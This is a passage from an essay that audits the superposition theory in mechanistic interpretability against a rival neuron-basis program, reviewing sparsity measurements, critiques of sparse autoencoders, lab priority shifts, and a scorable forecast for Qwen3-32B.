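Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the toy model, a smaller network should pack more unrelated features together when those features are rare. Instead, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a single neuron covered many kinds of car. If others can repeat this result with raters who don't know which network a neuron came from, it will count heavily against superposition as an explanation of these neurons.

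The circuit in which a car feature spreads over dog neurons also has problems. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata's explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new roles from its original one. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata describes the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

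Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more exact measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. Simulating a neuron token by token is harder, and simulations based on the descriptions recovered 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing a neuron.

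Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so a neuron that responded to both cars and cats would tend to add both concepts whenever it fired. They found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. A rater who looked only at the input texts could easily have called it polysemantic.

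### What the rival leaves standing

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, with the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So a complete account of one prediction could still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, however clean each one is.

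inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert similar tokens. They have not yet run that check on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

The two programs differ on what SAEs find. According to the summary of Cammarata's essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. In Claude 3 Sonnet, however, most of the features Templeton and colleagues sampled had no close match among neurons in earlier layers. The models and methods differ, so these results don't settle the question.

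The rival has limited bearing on the core because it concerns MLP neurons, while much of the evidence for extra features comes from the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs compression much more.

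We can see that greater need from a typical design. Suppose a transformer has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream and 32 MLP layers, each with four times as many neurons as there are dimensions. The total is

$$32\times4\times4{,}096=524{,}288$$

or 128 neurons per dimension. If every neuron has one clear job, and only 1% of those jobs amount to separate features, the neurons still write about 5,200 features into 4,096 dimensions. Clean neurons could therefore be evidence for superposition in the residual stream. But the jobs might be combinations of a smaller set of features.

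Limiting the theory to the residual stream would be a substantial retreat, since the examples that inspired it, involving cats, cars and dogs, were all about neurons. But the narrower theory would still predict that features outnumber dimensions in one part of a model and not in another.

### How others have judged the program

*EIS XIII*, a critique published soon after the Claude 3 Sonnet study, objected that the study relied on illustrative examples and cherry-picked demonstrations. It accepted that these were useful for science but argued that they didn't show that SAEs were competitive at finding and fixing problems in models. The first objection applies equally to the evidence that features are directions, which is strong for the features Templeton and colleagues chose but hasn't been established for most others.

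In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), Sharkey judges mechanistic interpretability by the ideas of the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn described sciences as working within a shared framework, or paradigm, until unsolved problems cause a crisis. Sharkey argues that the field inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and has gone through two waves. In the first, researchers studied individual neurons and ran into polysemanticity. The second began with the toy model and dictionary learning in 2022 and entered a crisis around 2025.

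The unsolved problems on Sharkey's list include the lack of a definition of a feature, feature splitting, and the geometry of features, which the paradigm does not explain. Most of them correspond to revisions in the protective belt. Under Kuhn's approach, their accumulation is a sign of trouble, while under Lakatos's, what matters is whether the attempts to solve them predicted anything new. Sharkey mentions a "flurry" of improvements to SAEs that dealt with one of the problems, the tendency of SAEs to underestimate how strongly features are active. Those improvements did not add to what the theory predicts about language models.

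Sharkey proposes decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This could supply the missing definition, but Sharkey helped develop the method and says it cannot yet handle large models. One could also accept Sharkey's history and still think the field lacks a good paradigm. When researchers fail to find a feature as a direction, they often can't tell whether the data, the choice of feature or the theory is at fault, so the theory is more useful for explaining successes than for predicting them.

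*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from many organizations, lists as one of those problems the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current methods of decomposing networks. *Case Study*, which assesses superposition against a checklist of scientific criteria, calls it "a validated theory looking for a confirmed instance in a real model". Given the evidence, that description is too harsh for the claim that features are directions, but about right for the claim that features outnumber dimensions.

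Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, criticize the whole field. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, that nobody can understand by tracing their smallest parts. They also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation a person could grasp without losing the unusual cases that matter most for safety. They describe the practical returns so far as "roughly nonexistent" and cite DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs.

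Their argument is about whether the research is worth funding, not whether models use superposition. The approach they prefer, representation engineering, looks for concepts in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them, so it depends on something close to the claim that features are directions.

The laboratories have also changed course. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. In a talk on the change, Neel Nanda described measuring progress by tasks that researchers can test on today's models. A reply to this approach, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, warns that only work that beats simpler methods on a metric will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. The untested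 claims about superposition are mostly of interest for understanding, so a team that has to improve a detector this year has little reason to check whether rare features overlap more.

Anthropic, where most of the program began, announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to decompose models completely and now favors work likely to help safety within 18 months. Inspecting activations has also become more urgent because models are solving more problems without writing out their reasoning. Because the shift is a response to urgency, it doesn't count against superposition, but it does make Anthropic less likely to test the remaining claims soon.

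### Objections to using Lakatos

Critics usually complain that Lakatos's criteria set no time limit for a degenerating program to recover. Paul Feyerabend pointed out that if researchers may wait for a recovery, they may always wait a little longer, so the criteria can't establish when to stop. Lakatos accepted that people may stay with a degenerating program, provided they admit how badly it is doing. The criteria are still enough for an audit, which assesses a program's record rather than deciding what researchers should work on.

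Hindsight also makes it easier to see which revisions mattered. If Goodfire had not studied Llama 3.1 8B, the idea of curves would probably still be ad hoc₂. Three of the six revisions could change class within a year, so the classifications describe the record as of December 2026.

The choice of core is a more serious problem, since the auditor makes it after seeing the results. If we put one-dimensional features in the core, the program lost part of its core between 2023 and 2026, but if we put them in the belt, the same findings are one of its successes. The table of claims doesn't depend on that choice, so it deserves more weight than the label "progressive".

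It is too early to say that either program has overtaken the other. The superposition program is four years old, which may be too young to judge, since Lakatos's examples took decades. The neuron program has existed in its present form for only about two months. Its supporters have published few risky predictions of their own, and most of the measurements come from Goodfire, where Cammarata works.

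### Which kinds of claim carry over

To decide how far to trust the next result from a toy model, a forecaster can start with the past success rate. If we count a mixed result as half a success, the claims tested since December 2022 score four out of nine, or 44%. With the May 2024 cut-off, the score is 6.5 out of ten, or 65%. So we can give a new claim roughly even odds, then adjust for the kind of claim it is.

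The claims that failed depended on features being independent or equally important, or on a squared-error loss. Those that did better mainly depended on features adding together and interfering with one another, as they also seem to do in language models. The most useful questions about a toy-model claim are therefore which of the toy's assumptions it needs and whether anyone has checked them in the real model.

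| Kind of claim | Record | Confidence for a similar model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can find features as directions and use some of them to change behavior | Worked from one layer up to Claude 3 Sonnet | About 90% |
| A quantity goes up or down under some condition | Right for mixtures of experts, conflicting for robust networks | About 65% |
| A quantity changes with size at a given rate | Loss exponent close to 1, though already known | About 60% |
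| Removing superposition gives readable neurons | Wrong because of the loss function | About 25% |
| Features form a particular shape | Wrong for even spacing and right angles | About 15% |

These percentages are rough judgments from a handful of cases. A claim about shape should get more than 15% if researchers derived the shape from correlations in real text, as Prieto and colleagues did with the circle of months.

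All the figures should move towards 50% for models unlike those in the record. Most of the evidence comes from models that are small or more than two years old, and today's strongest models can do more reasoning without writing it down. For a model trained in a substantially different way, moving each figure a third of the way to 50% seems reasonable, which turns 90% into about 77% and 15% into about 27%.

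### A forecast that can be scored

The claim that features outnumber dimensions is central to the theory and still has only weak support, so it makes a good example. The forecast below applies it to an MLP layer, where superposition conflicts with the neuron program. It uses Qwen3-32B, which is about four times the size of the model in which Paulo and Belrose counted recurring features.

| Part | Forecast |
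|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-32B, middle MLP layer, with N neurons |
| Quantity | Directions that recur in two SAEs trained on separate collections of text, each with 8N dictionary entries |
| Rule for a match | Cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and no other match for either direction |
| Threshold | At least 1.25N recurring directions, and at least twice as many as in a copy of the model with shuffled weights |
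| Probability if the 2022 theory is right about neurons | 70% |
| Probability if the neuron program is right | 20% |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |

Several details keep the test from favoring either side. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it may need two opposite directions to represent one neuron that takes both positive and negative values. Clean neurons alone could then produce up to 2N directions, so a direction and its opposite have to be counted as one. The shuffled copy controls for patterns that come from the text or the SAE. The result counts only if both SAEs on the trained model explain at least 70% of the variance.

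If the two programs are equally credible at the start, the overall probability of reaching the threshold is

$$0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.2=0.45$$

Reaching the threshold would give a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and raise the theory's probability from 50% to about 78%. Falling short would give a ratio of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and lower the probability from 50% to about 27%. If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the claim stays listed as untested.

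Researchers could run the same count on the residual stream beside that layer, using its number of dimensions in place of N. Linsefors's view implies that the count should pass the threshold in the residual stream but not in the MLP layer. If it passed in neither, the directions that recur in other models would look more like a product of the SAEs or of those particular models, and the second half of the core would be much harder to defend.
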